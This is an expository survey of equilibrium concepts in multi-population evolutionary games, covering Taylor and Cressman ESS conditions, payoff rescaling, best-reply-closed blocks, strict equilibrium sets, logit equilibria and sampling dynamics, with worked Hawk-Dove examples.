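The threshold is 1/2 for k = 1, 5/9 for k = 4, and about 0.83 for k = 100. For every w below 1, some choice of units makes (2/3, 2/3) fail Taylor's condition, while the Cressman threshold is 1/2 in all units.

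A drawing shows why Cressman's threshold does not move when a population's payoffs are rescaled. With h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical axis, each population has a line of states at which Hawk and Dove earn the same payoff. The lines have slopes of −w/(1 − w) for population 1 and −(1 − w)/w for population 2, and they cross at (2/3, 2/3). Population 1's line is steeper exactly when w is above 1/2. Rescaling a population's payoffs does not move its line, because equal payoffs stay equal. Cressman and Apaloo use the same test for two species that each divide between two feeding grounds, where an animal's fitness falls linearly as either species becomes more crowded. A state with both species on both grounds is a two-species ESS if and only if species 1's line is steeper.

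The scaling problem also arises in the example of the two towns, where 1,100 drivers from A and 700 from B use the motorway at equilibrium. If these numbers change by d_A and d_B thousand, Taylor's sum in minutes is −20(d_A² + d_A d_B + d_B²), which is negative unless d_A and d_B are both zero. So the state is a Taylor ESS, although both towns mix. If payoffs are in money instead, and drivers from B value a minute k times as highly as drivers from A, the condition holds only for k between about 0.07 and 13.9, even though k does not affect anyone's choice of road.

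For two populations, there is a way to reconcile the two conditions. Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, use the fact that when payoffs are linear and both populations use all their strategies, a state is a Cressman ESS if and only if some positive number r makes

(population 1's term) + r × (population 2's term) < 0

for every other state. A Cressman ESS of this kind is therefore a Taylor ESS at some exchange rate between the two populations' payoffs. In the game with k = 4, choosing r = 1/4 restores the original sum.

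In one example from the 2025 paper, the terms are −0.75d1² − 3d1d2 and −0.75d2² + 7d1d2. At least one is negative for every nonzero shift, so the state is a Cressman ESS. Their unweighted sum contains 4d1d2 and is positive when d1 = d2 ≠ 0, so the state is not a Taylor ESS. If the second term is weighted by r = 3/7, the cross terms cancel and the sum is negative for every nonzero shift.

With three populations, an exchange rate need not exist. Suppose that Hawk's advantage in population 1 depends on the share of Hawks in population 1, with weight w, and in population 2, with weight 1 − w. Population 2 depends on population 3 in the same way, and population 3 on population 1. Cressman's condition fails at (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) only if each population that has changed has moved in the opposite direction to the one it depends on. This is impossible around a ring of three, so the state is a Cressman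 ESS for every positive w.

If the Hawk shares move by a small multiple ε of (2, −1, −1), Taylor's sum is −1.5(9w − 3)ε², which is positive when w is below 1/3. Weighting the populations does not rule out a positive sum. If each population in turn gets the +2, the three weighted sums add up to the unweighted sum times the total weight, so at least one of them is positive. This agrees with the result of Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer that an N-species ESS guarantees less than its name suggests when agents use pure strategies.

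Linearity also matters. Dubey and colleagues give a game between two populations in which agents interact in threes, so payoffs depend on squares of the shares. When effects within each population are weak, the game has a mixed state that satisfies Cressman's condition but for which no suitable r exists.

### Why matching between populations leaves only pure states

If agents meet only members of other populations, Taylor's and Cressman's conditions agree whatever the units, because only strict equilibria satisfy either one. Suppose that x is a Cressman ESS, and therefore a Nash equilibrium, of a game without own-population effects, and that some population p has a best response z^p to x other than x^p.

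1. Let a small fraction ε of population p drift towards z^p, so that y^p = x^p + ε(z^p − x^p), and leave every other population unchanged.
2. The terms for the other populations are zero, because they have not moved.
3. Population p's payoffs depend only on the other populations, so F^p(y) = F^p(x).
4. Population p's term is therefore ε(z^p − x^p)·F^p(x), which is zero because z^p and x^p are both best responses to x.

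No term is negative, which contradicts Cressman's condition. So x^p must be the only best response for every population p. A mix can't be the only best response, because each strategy in it would do equally well alone. Every population therefore uses one pure strategy, which has a strictly higher payoff than its other strategies.

Conversely, every strict equilibrium is a Taylor ESS, because the strategies in use stay strictly better at all nearby states and any population that changes its behaviour does worse. Without own-population effects, strict equilibria, Taylor ESSs and Cressman ESSs are the same states. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, state this equivalence for games with any number of players, each from a separate population, and note that Selten's criterion selects the same states.

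The mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes shows the drift. At that equilibrium, 3/5 of the opera fans and 2/5 of the film fans go to the opera. If the share of opera fans who go rises to 0.65, no opera fan loses anything, because the payoff from each choice depends only on what the film fans do, so nothing in the opera fans' payoffs pushes the share back to 0.60.

This result is a serious drawback of treating equilibrium as resistance to invasion. Some games, such as one between tax inspectors and taxpayers, have only mixed equilibria, and these games have no ESS if individuals never meet members of their own population. Cressman and Apaloo call this unsatisfactory because the concept becomes so restrictive. Sandholm points out that the restriction seldom applies outside random matching.

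### Mixed states that repel invaders

Own-population effects allow a mix to resist invasion even when the populations differ sharply. At w = 0.4, (1, 1/6) is a hybrid equilibrium, in which population 1 is all Hawk and population 2 mixes. Let population 1's share of Hawks fall by a, which cannot be negative because everybody there is already a Hawk, and let population 2's share change by b. Hawk's advantage becomes 0.25 + 0.6a − 0.9b in population 1 and 0.9a − 0.6b in population 2. Taylor's sum is

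−a(0.25 + 0.6a − 0.9b) + b(0.9a − 0.6b) = −0.25a + 1.8ab − 0.6a² − 0.6b².

When a is positive and b is below about 0.14, −0.25a outweighs 1.8ab. When a is zero, only −0.6b² remains. The sum is therefore negative at every other state close to (1, 1/6), so the hybrid is a mixed Taylor ESS. It is also regular, since Hawk is strictly better in population 1 and any move within population 2's mix hurts the agents who make it. The same reasoning holds for every w between 1/3 and 1/2.

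The choice of payoff units does not affect whether this state is a Taylor ESS. Multiplying population 2's payoffs by 4 changes the sum to −0.25a + 4.5ab − 0.6a² − 2.4b², which is still negative when b is below about 0.055, though the neighbourhood is smaller. With linear payoffs, the scaling dispute can affect a quasistrict equilibrium only if at least two populations mix. If only one does, the deciding term comes from that population alone, and a change of units cannot reverse its sign.

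For the Hawk-Dove game with its original payoffs, the two conditions select the same states at every w:

| w | Taylor and Cressman ESSs (h1, h2) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | (1, 1 − 1/(3w)) and (1 − 1/(3w), 1) |
| 1/2 | none |
| above 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) only |

At w = 1/2, the equilibria form a line, and a small move along it leaves every payoff tied, so no point on the line can be an ESS. The line as a whole might still resist invasion.

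Hybrids also appear in the model of species and feeding grounds. When species 2's line is steeper, Cressman and Apaloo find two ESSs. The species occupy separate grounds at one, while at the other all of species 2 is on the first ground and species 1 is split between both grounds.

### Nash-Pareto pairs

Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund proposed a weaker condition that some mixed equilibria of matching games can meet. A Nash equilibrium x between two populations is a Nash-Pareto pair if, for every state y that the populations can reach by shifting to other best responses to x, one population's new mix does better at y than its old mix only when the other population's new mix does worse than its old one.

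The tax inspectors illustrate the condition. Suppose that cheating pays a taxpayer 1 − 2s more than honesty, where s is the share of returns that inspectors audit. Suppose also that auditing pays an inspector 4c − 1 more than not auditing, where c is the share of cheats. At the only equilibrium, a quarter of taxpayers cheat and inspectors audit half the returns. If c changes by d1 and s by d2, the terms for the two populations are

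−2d1d2 for taxpayers and +4d1d2 for inspectors.

When both shares rise, the inspectors' new mix does better than the old one and the taxpayers' does worse. When one rises and the other falls, the taxpayers' new mix does better and the inspectors' does worse. The equilibrium is therefore a Nash-Pareto pair. It is not a Cressman ESS, since both terms are zero if only one population moves. It is not a Taylor ESS for any exchange rate r, because the weighted sum is zero for every shift when r = 1/2 and positive for some shifts when r has any other value.

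In the Battle of the Sexes, both terms are +5d1d2, so both populations gain if both move towards the opera, and the mixed equilibrium is not a Nash-Pareto pair. In Hawk-Dove at w = 0, both terms are −1.5d1d2, and (2/3, 2/3) is not a Nash-Pareto pair because both populations gain if one moves towards Hawk and the other towards Dove. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a Nash-Pareto pair when the populations' interests conflict, but not when they can both gain at once.

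### Why some definitions allow mixed states

Dubey and colleagues (2025) report that a two-species ESS, their name for a state that meets Cressman's condition, can be mixed even in games without own-population effects. This appears to contradict the proof that only pure states qualify, but the two results require the condition to hold for different sets of states y.

They distinguish two ways of applying it. They attribute the first, which they call the face-value perspective, to Cressman. Under it, y may be any nearby state other than x, including one in which only a single population has changed. The proof uses such a state, so mixed ESSs are impossible under this perspective. Under the simultaneous deviation perspective, both populations must have changed, which rules out the drift in step 1 of the proof. The inspectors' equilibrium then qualifies as an ESS, because one of −2d1d2 and 4d1d2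 is negative whenever d1 and d2 are both nonzero.

They defend the second reading by arguing that some mixed equilibria are stable under dynamics other than the replicator dynamic, so a definition that excludes all mixed equilibria would miss these cases. But the simplest disturbance is a change in one population. Mutations in two species rarely coincide, so a definition that ignores states in which only one population has changed leaves out the ones the populations are most likely to reach first.

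Even with simultaneous deviations, an equilibrium at which both populations mix can qualify only if each uses exactly two strategies. Suppose instead that one of them, say population 1, uses three or more. Population 1's mix can then change in at least two independent directions, so for any small change in population 2's mix, some nonzero change in population 1's mix makes population 1's term exactly zero. The condition then requires population 2's term to be negative. But reversing the change in population 1 leaves its own term at zero and flips the sign of population 2's, so the condition fails for one of the two changes.

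Rock-Paper-Scissors between two populations shows how an ESS differs from a Nash-Pareto pair. At the equilibrium, each population puts a third of its mass on each strategy. If both shift slightly towards Rock by the same amount, each population's new mix earns exactly as much as its old one. Since neither new mix earns less, the state is not an ESS under either perspective. It is still a Nash-Pareto pair, because one population's gain is always the other's loss and the definition permits ties.

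## Equilibrium as a set of states

The invasion tests predict nothing for a game that has neither own-population effects nor a strict equilibrium. Changing the rule of adjustment doesn't solve this problem. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, cite results by Hofbauer and Swinkels and by Hart and Mas-Colell on classes of games in which every game has a single, mixed equilibrium. For any reasonable deterministic rule of adjustment, each class contains at least one game whose equilibrium is not stable. A third view of equilibrium therefore predicts a set of states. In its simplest form, it specifies which strategies stay in use but not how many agents use each.

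### Strategies closed under best replies

A block consists of one or more strategies for each population. The states that use only the strategies in a block form a face of the state space.

A block is closed under best replies if, at every state on its face, all the best responses of every population belong to the block. Basu and Weibull (1991) introduced the idea in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior* and called such blocks "curb" for short. If all agents expect play to stay inside such a block, none has a reason to choose a strategy outside it.

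A strict equilibrium is a closed block with one strategy per population. The whole game is always a closed block, so every finite game has at least one minimal closed block, meaning one that contains no smaller closed block. Basu and Weibull prove the same for infinite strategy sets, provided these are closed and bounded and payoffs are continuous. They also show that every strategy in a minimal closed block is a best response to some play inside the block, because removing a strategy that is not would leave a smaller closed block.

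Every closed block also contains a Nash equilibrium. If agents could use only the strategies in the block, this smaller game would have an equilibrium, where nobody would gain by switching within the block. Nobody would gain by leaving the block either, because it contains all the best responses to that state, so the state is also an equilibrium of the full game.

### A game with two closed blocks

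In Matching Pennies, two agents each choose strategy 1 or 2. The agent from population 1 wins if the choices match, and the agent from population 2 wins if they differ. Winning pays 1 and losing pays −1. Now add a third strategy, which does well only against itself. Each cell gives the payoff of population 1 and then of population 2:

| Population 1's strategy | Population 2 plays 1 | Population 2 plays 2 | Population 2 plays 3 |
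|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| 3 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The block in which both populations use only strategies 1 and 2 is closed under best replies. If a share q of population 2 plays strategy 1, members of population 1 earn 2q − 1 from strategy 1 and 1 − 2q from strategy 2. At least one of these payoffs is 0 or more, while strategy 3 earns −1, so strategy 3 is never a best response. The same is true for population 2, with the payoffs of strategies 1 and 2 exchanged.

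It contains no smaller closed block, because the best responses form a cycle. If population 2 plays 1, population 1's best response is 1. Population 2's best response to that is 2, population 1's best response is then 2, and population 2's best response is then 1 again.

The block in which both populations use only strategy 3 is also closed. Against strategy 3, strategy 3 earns 1 and the others earn 0, so this state is a strict equilibrium.

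The game has three Nash equilibria: both populations split evenly between strategies 1 and 2, both play only 3, or both put a quarter of their members on 1, a quarter on 2 and half on 3. Only the second, which is strict, satisfies Taylor's and Cressman's conditions. On the set view, play can also stay among strategies 1 and 2 indefinitely, even though everybody would earn more at the strict equilibrium.

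The long-run outcome depends on the initial state. Under the best-response dynamic, a few agents at a time switch to a current best response. If a share y3 of the other population plays 3, strategy 3 earns 2y3 − 1, which is negative when y3 is below one half. If less than half of each population initially plays 3, no revising agent chooses it, and its share falls towards zero in both. If more than two thirds of each population plays 3, it is the only best response, and both populations converge on it. Between these limits, the outcome also depends on how the remaining agents divide between 1 and 2.

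### Closed under better replies

Agents who imitate others or adjust gradually may switch to a strategy that is better than their current one but not the best. To cover them, Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal-Form Games*, use a stricter closure condition. A strategy is a weakly better reply to a state if it earns at least its population's average payoff there. A block is closed under weakly better replies if it contains every weakly better reply to every state on its face. Such a block is also closed under best replies, because a best reply always earns at least the average.

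Their main theorem concerns games in which each role has its own population and agents meet only members of the other populations. It covers the adjustment rules, such as the replicator dynamic, under which a strategy in use gains share exactly when it earns more than its population's average, and an unused strategy stays unused. A set of states is asymptotically stable if play that starts near the set stays near it and converges to it. Under every such rule, a face is asymptotically stable if and only if its block is closed under weakly better replies.

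Weibull's textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) gives a proof in two halves. First suppose that the block is closed.

1. At every state on the face, each strategy outside the block earns strictly less than its population's average.
2. Payoffs are continuous, so this is also true at all states close enough to the face.
3. From such a state, the outside strategies lose share at a rate that stays above some positive minimum, and play converges to the face.

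Now suppose that the block is not closed, so that some outside strategy earns at least the average at a state on the face. Its advantage over the average is a weighted average of its advantages at the face's corners, where each population uses one strategy, so at some corner it does at least as well as the strategy in use. If a few agents adopt it at that corner, their share doesn't shrink, because no other strategy is present to displace them, and play never returns to the face.

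The second half of the proof explains why ties count, and the three-strategy game contains one. Where population 1 plays 1 and population 2 plays 2, members of population 1 earn −1, exactly what strategy 3 would give them. If 5% of them switch to 3, they do as well as the other 95% and the state stays where it is. The block of strategies 1 and 2 is thus closed under best replies but not under weakly better ones. Other values for what strategy 3 earns against 1 or 2 give different answers:

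| Payoff of strategy 3 against 1 or 2 | Is the block {1, 2} closed under best replies? | And under weakly better replies? |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | yes | yes |
| from −1 to just below 0 | yes | no |
| 0 or above | no | no |

At exactly −1 the failure is fragile, because one member of population 1 who tried strategy 2 would earn 1 and attract imitators. At −0.9 the failure is more substantial, because strategy 3 then earns 0.1 more than strategy 1 at that corner and its share grows.

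Ritzberger and Weibull also prove that every attracting face contains a connected set of Nash equilibria that is robust to small changes in payoffs, meaning that every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to the set. So the sets in which agents settle always contain robust equilibria, even though agents in these models need not reason at all.

### Why a single stable state must be strict

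A state in which every population uses only one strategy is the smallest kind of face. Its block is closed under weakly better replies only if every other strategy earns strictly less, that is, only if the state is a strict equilibrium.

The theorem about faces doesn't cover mixed states, but Weibull's book gives a separate argument for them under the replicator dynamic. Without own-population effects, the motion preserves volume after its speed is adjusted in a way that leaves every path unchanged. A small cloud of starting states may stretch or bend, but it can't shrink to a point, so no mixed state attracts. The same argument shows that no closed set wholly inside a face, away from its edges, can attract. In the three-strategy game, for example, no small region around the even split between strategies 1 and 2 can attract, even among states that use only those two strategies.

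Under the replicator dynamic, a single state is attracting if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Some other rules of the same general type make a mixed equilibrium attracting in particular games, but a prediction that holds for every rule of this type must be either a strict equilibrium or a set of more than one state.

### Sets made up of equilibria

A face usually contains many states that are not equilibria. Another approach groups only Nash equilibria. The equilibria of a finite game form finitely many connected pieces, called components, which may be points, lines or larger shapes. Lines are common in games where agents move in turn, because a plan for a situation that never arises can vary without affecting anyone's payoff.

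Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, objects that in the usual invasion test the mutants who upset a state may themselves be using a poor strategy, so it isn't clear why anyone would have become one. He therefore considers only entrants whose strategies are best responses to the state that results after they arrive. An equilibrium evolutionarily stable set is a closed set of Nash equilibria that no sufficiently small group of such entrants can lead the population out of, and that contains no smaller set of this kind. Swinkels proves that every such set is a whole component of the set of Nash equilibria.

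Balkenborg (1994), in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability*, extended strictness from single states to sets of states. A strict equilibrium set is a set of Nash equilibria such that if one population shifts to any other best response, the new state is also in the set. A population may therefore have several best responses at a state in the set.

One example in Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics has such a set. Its payoffs fit a story in which agents from two populations meet to do a job, each bringing either new or old equipment. Both earn 1 unless both bring old equipment, in which case both earn 0. Let p and q be the shares of the two populations with new equipment. The equilibria are all the states in which at least one population uses only new equipment. On a square with axes p and q, they form the two edges that meet at the corner p = q = 1.

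The line attracts as a whole, but no single point on it does. If population 1 has only new equipment, members of population 2 earn 1 whatever they bring, so if q changes from 0.50 to 0.49, nothing moves it back. Whenever both populations have some old equipment, new equipment earns more in each, and its share rises in both. Under the replicator dynamic the ratio of q to p stays constant, so play that starts at (0.6, 0.3) ends at (1, 0.5), while play that starts at (0.6, 0.5) ends at (1, 0.83).

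The line is also a strict equilibrium set. A population has a tie only when the other uses only new equipment, and then its choice can't take the state off the line. The line also meets Swinkels's condition. If both populations had some old equipment after an entry, only new equipment would be a best response, so satisfied entrants would all bring it. But entrants with new equipment can't introduce old equipment into a population that has none, so such an entry can't take the state off the line.

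Other lines of equilibria fail. In the Chain Store game, which Cressman and Apaloo analyse, a potential entrant into a market can stay out, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent firm 4. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can accept, which gives each of them 2, or ruin the market, which gives both 0. Entry and acceptance form a strict equilibrium. There is also a line of equilibria in which every entrant stays out because at least half of the incumbents would ruin the market.

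The weak point is the end of the line where exactly half the incumbents would ruin the market, because entering and staying out then both pay 1. Suppose that 2% of the entrants come in and the share of incumbents who would ruin the market falls to 49%. Entering then pays 1.02, and accepting is the better reply to the entries that occur. Both groups gain from the change, and the state is no longer on the line. The line is not a strict equilibrium set either, because entrants at that end can come in without lowering their payoff, and the resulting state is not an equilibrium.

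Balkenborg and Schlag (2007), in *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria*, consider connected, closed sets of rest points that include a state in which each population uses a single strategy. They prove that, under certain rules of adjustment, any such set that attracts is a strict equilibrium set and a whole component of Nash equilibria. The converse holds for two-player games, and for games with any number of players under the replicator dynamic.

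### How much such sets predict

The main objection to closed blocks is that they can be too large to rule much out. In Matching Pennies without a third strategy, the only closed block is the whole game, which is no prediction at all. Some games also have a good part of their strategies outside the equilibrium and still have no smaller closed block. Basu and Weibull give this one, with population 1's payoff first in each cell:

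| Population 1's strategy | Population 2 plays Left | Population 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |

At the only equilibrium, two thirds of population 1 play Top and one third Middle, and a quarter of population 2 play Left. Nobody plays Bottom, but the only closed block includes it. The block is a larger prediction than the equilibrium, and it is reasonable here. Bottom is population 1's best response as soon as the share playing Left exceeds one third, which isn't far from a quarter, and that share can drift because members of population 2 are indifferent at the equilibrium.

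The objection has more force against closure under weakly better replies. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics add a strategy C to a version of Matching Pennies in which winning gives 4 and losing gives 0. C gives ε, between 0 and 2, whatever the opponent does. An even mix of the two original strategies always earns more than C, so C is never a best response, and the two original strategies form a block closed under best replies. But in a population that is losing nearly every match, C earns more than the average, so its share grows for a while under imitation. The smallest block closed under weakly better replies is therefore the entire game, however small ε is. Well-informed people would hardly ever choose C, so for them closure under best replies gives the more plausible prediction.

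Balkenborg and his co-authors narrow the prediction further by making a stronger assumption about how people break ties. When several best responses tie, their agents consider only those that are the unique best response throughout some region of nearby states. In the equipment example, old equipment never qualifies, so the prediction shrinks from the bent line to the corner where everybody uses new equipment.

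In other games, closed blocks are informative on their own. Weibull's book applies the stricter test to a signalling game called Beer-Quiche. An owner, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, signals strength or weakness and receives a lower payoff if the signal is false. An intruder then fights or retreats. Each role has four strategies, and the smallest closed block keeps two for each. The owner either always signals strength or signals truthfully, and the intruder either always retreats or fights only after a signal of weakness. This block excludes a whole component of equilibria in which even strong owners signal weakness. Swinkels's condition also rejects that component. *On finding curb sets in extensive games* (2003) shows that games in which agents move in turn and see all earlier moves have only one minimal block closed under best replies. In the Chain Store game,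 this block consists of entry and acceptance.

Own-population effects can make closed blocks much too large. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game, where 40% of meetings are within an agent's own population, the state with only Hawks in population 1 and one sixth Hawks in population 2 is a Taylor ESS. A block that contains this equilibrium must include Hawk for population 1 and both strategies for population 2. Its face then includes the state in which everybody is a Hawk. Dove is population 1's best response there, so a closed block must include Dove for population 1 too. The only closed block around the equilibrium is therefore the whole game, although the equilibrium is stable by itself.

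## Equilibrium when agents respond with noise or from samples

When agents respond exactly, a tiny payoff difference can switch a whole population from Hawk to Dove. Real agents misjudge payoffs, and many know only the few opponents they have met. A fourth view of equilibrium therefore defines it as a state that reproduces itself when every population responds to it imperfectly.

### Logit choice

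The most common model of imperfect response is logit choice. At social state x, the mass of population p that chooses strategy i is

m_p exp(F^p_i(x)/η) / Σ_j exp(F^p_j(x)/η),

where the sum runs over population p's strategies and η > 0 is the noise level. The odds of choosing i over j are exp((F^p_i − F^p_j)/η), so only payoff differences matter. At η = 0.1, agents choose a strategy that pays 0.1 more about 2.7 times as often as the other, and one that pays 0.5 more about 148 times as often. As η grows, choices approach an even split, and as η shrinks, they approach an exact best response.

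A logit equilibrium is a state at which this formula returns x^p for every population p. It is the best-known case of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In their model, each agent's payoffs include a random shock that only the agent sees, and the agent chooses the best strategy given the shocks. Shocks with a bell-like distribution called the double exponential produce the logit formula. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins 2004, journal version 2005) also describes a derivation without shocks. If agents lose payoff by concentrating their choices on a few strategies, and entropy measures how spread out the choices are, the logit formula gives their best mix.

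Every strategy has positive mass at a logit equilibrium, because an exponential is never zero. A state in which a whole population uses one strategy, such as a strict equilibrium, therefore can't be a logit equilibrium. Osawa explains this positive mass with "virtual" payoffs, which add a bonus of −η log(s) to each strategy's payoff, where s is the share of agents who use it. The logit equilibria of the original game are the Nash equilibria of the game with virtual payoffs. The bonus grows without limit as s approaches zero, so every strategy is used in equilibrium.

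As η goes to zero, any limit point of the logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that strategy i has a lower payoff than strategy j at the limit. Payoffs are continuous, so the gap exceeds some d > 0 at nearby logit equilibria. The mass on i is then at most exp(−d/η) times the mass on j, and this factor goes to zero. So only strategies with the highest payoff have positive mass in the limit.

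### Logit equilibria of the Hawk-Dove game

In the coupled Hawk-Dove game with w = 0.4, where 40% of meetings are inside an agent's own population, a logit equilibrium satisfies

η ln(h1/(1 − h1)) = 1 − 0.6h1 − 0.9h2 and
η ln(h2/(1 − h2)) = 1 − 0.6h2 − 0.9h1.

The right-hand sides are Hawk's payoff advantages in the two populations. At η = 0.05, one solution is (0.956, 0.302). Hawk's advantage in population 1 is then 0.154, which gives odds of about 22 to 1 for Hawk, or 95.6%. In population 2, Hawk's payoff is 0.042 lower than Dove's, which gives 30.2%. The state therefore reproduces itself. Smaller values of η bring the solutions closer to the Nash equilibria:

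| η | Logit equilibrium with equal shares | Logit equilibrium with more Hawks in population 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.631, 0.631) | none |
| 0.05 | (0.647, 0.647) | (0.956, 0.302) |
| 0.02 | (0.658, 0.658) | (0.99997, 0.211) |
| limit as η → 0 | (2/3, 2/3) | (1, 1/6) |

Noise also changes which equilibria are stable. Sandholm writes the logit dynamic for several populations, each with its own mass. In this dynamic, each population moves towards its logit response. If population 1's share of Hawks rises by a small d from the equilibrium with equal shares h, and population 2's falls by d, the share of Hawks that population 1 faces falls by 0.2d. This raises Hawk's advantage in population 1 by 0.3d and the logit response by 0.3d × h(1 − h)/η. The shift grows if the response rises by more than d, which happens when the noise level η is below about 0.069. The populations then move apart towards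 the state near (1, 1/6) or its mirror image. At higher noise levels, the state with equal shares is stable, although exact best responses would drive the populations away from (2/3, 2/3).

Hofbauer and Hopkins note that every regular Nash equilibrium, meaning an isolated and quasistrict one, has a logit equilibrium near it when η is small. This can fail for a line of Nash equilibria. In the game with new and old equipment, the Nash equilibria are all the states in which at least one population has only new equipment. At η = 0.1, the game has only three logit equilibria, in which the shares with new equipment are (0.992, 0.520), (0.520, 0.992) and (0.837, 0.837). The first two are stable and approach (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) as η shrinks, while the third is unstable. When nearly everybody in population 1 has new equipment, members of population 2 are almost indifferent, so noise splits them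 evenly. Agents who break ties by the refined rule of Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics would instead all bring new equipment, so the prediction depends on how agents treat strategies that are nearly tied.

### Mixes that are stable under every kind of noise

A mix that is stable under logit choice may be unstable under another form of noise. Hofbauer and Hopkins ask when an isolated equilibrium is stable under every form, in games between two populations that meet only each other and both use all their strategies at the equilibrium. Each population drifts towards its perturbed best response, which maximises expected payoff plus a small term that favours spreading choices out. This term can be any function that is smooth, strictly concave and infinitely steep near the edges of the set of mixes. The equilibrium is stable under all these rules, at arbitrarily small noise levels, if and only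 if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. A game is a rescaled zero-sum game if it can be made zero-sum by multiplying all of a population's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant to all of a population's payoffs against a given opposing strategy. Neither adjustment changes which strategies are best.

The tax inspectors' game meets the condition. When the shares of cheats and audits shift by d1 and d2, taxpayers gain −2d1d2 and inspectors gain 4d1d2, so doubling the taxpayers' payoffs makes the gains cancel for every shift. In the Battle of the Sexes, and in Hawk-Dove at w = 0, the two populations' gains are always equal, so no positive factors can make them cancel. Hofbauer and Hopkins call such games rescaled partnership games and prove that their fully mixed equilibria are unstable under every perturbed best response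 when the noise is small enough.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some joint shift makes both populations' new mixes better than their old ones. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that some form of noise makes each population respond by moving further in the direction of its own shift. At small noise levels this response is stronger than the pull back towards the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is unstable. A mix that is stable under every form of noise therefore allows no shift that benefits both populations. Nor can any shift hurt both, because reversing one population's part of it would turn both losses into gains. So whenever one population gains, the other does not, which is the condition for a Nash-Pareto pair. For a fully mixed equilibrium, this is possible only if one population's gain is always the same negative multiple of the other's.

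The proof in the other direction adds up what the two populations could still gain by moving to their perturbed best responses, weighted so that their conflicting interests cancel. This total falls to zero, so at any noise level play converges from every starting point to a unique perturbed equilibrium.

Stability under every form of noise is a demanding standard. Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg found many games with three strategies per population whose mixed equilibria are stable under some forms but not others. Hofbauer and Hopkins defend the stricter standard by arguing that nobody knows which form of noise is right. Their class includes some forms that random payoff shocks could not produce, and they conjecture that the theorem also holds for payoff shocks alone. With two strategies per population, the form of noise makes no difference, and almost every game is either a rescaled zero-sum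 game or a rescaled partnership game.

### Best responses to a sample

In the logit model, agents know the payoffs but respond to them with noise. In a model Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 2003, agents choose exactly but see only a sample of opponents. Daisuke Oyama, Sandholm and Olivier Tercieux studied the resulting dynamic in 2015. Occasionally, an agent observes k randomly drawn opponents and plays a best response as if the sample were the whole population. A sampling equilibrium is a state that this rule leaves unchanged.

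In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawk is the best response when fewer than two thirds of opponents are Hawks. A sample of two can contain only 0%, 50% or 100% Hawks, so an agent plays Dove only if both sampled opponents are Hawks. If the true share of Hawks is y, the probability of choosing Hawk is 1 − y². At the state (0.9, 0.4) with w = 0.4, members of population 1 face 60% Hawks and members of population 2 face 70%. Different rules then give these shares of agents who choose Hawk:

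| Rule | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 100% | 0% |
| Logit choice, η = 0.1 | 73% | 38% |
| Best response to a sample of 20 | 75% | 39% |
| Best response to a sample of 2 | 64% | 51% |
| Best experienced payoff, 2 trials of each strategy | 56% | 47% |

When agents sample three opponents, Hawk and Dove earn the same payoff against a sample of two Hawks and a Dove. The share of Hawks in population 1's response can then be anywhere from 35% to 78%, depending on how agents break the tie. The exact best response would be a single point, all Hawks, because Hawk is strictly better at the true state.

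A sampling equilibrium with k = 2 and equal shares satisfies h = 1 − h², so h is about 0.618. For w = 0.4 it is the only sampling equilibrium. When each population drifts towards its sampling response, this equilibrium is stable if w exceeds about 0.10, while (2/3, 2/3) is stable under exact best responses only if w is above 1/2.

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, prove that when agents meet only the other population (w = 0) and all have the same sample size k ≥ 2, the only sampling equilibrium with Hawks and Doves in both populations is unstable. For k = 2, if the share of Hawks in one population rises by a small d, the share of Hawks in the other population's response falls by 1.24d. They show that this factor is above 1 for every k ≥ 2, so deviations grow.

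The mix can be stable if sample sizes differ. In one of their examples, 30% of agents sample two opponents, 70% sample 50, and Hawk is the best response unless at least 95% of opponents are Hawks. Both populations can then settle at about 80% Hawks. Nearly all the agents with large samples play Hawk and continue to do so when the state changes slightly. Only the 30% with small samples react, which is too few to make the populations diverge. By their calculation, play converges to this state from about 88% of all starting states.

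Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023, *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*) extend the argument to all two-strategy coordination games between two populations, which include Hawk-Dove if the strategy names are swapped in one population. They also find that moderate logit noise can stabilise a mix if it varies among agents, but that noise equal across a population must be implausibly high to do so. In the Hawk-Dove game at w = 0, the common noise level would have to exceed about 0.36. At that level, 6% of agents who face only Doves would still play Dove, although Hawk's payoff is twice as high.

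### Samples and noise together

Osawa combines the two models for a single population. In a sampling logit equilibrium, each agent draws a sample of k opponents and then makes a logit choice based on it. This equilibrium approaches the full-information logit equilibrium as k grows, and the sampling equilibrium as the noise level η goes to zero. In Hawk-Dove with η = 0.1 and k = 2, the equilibrium share of Hawks is 0.603, compared with 0.631 with logit noise alone, 0.618 with sampling alone and 0.667 with neither.

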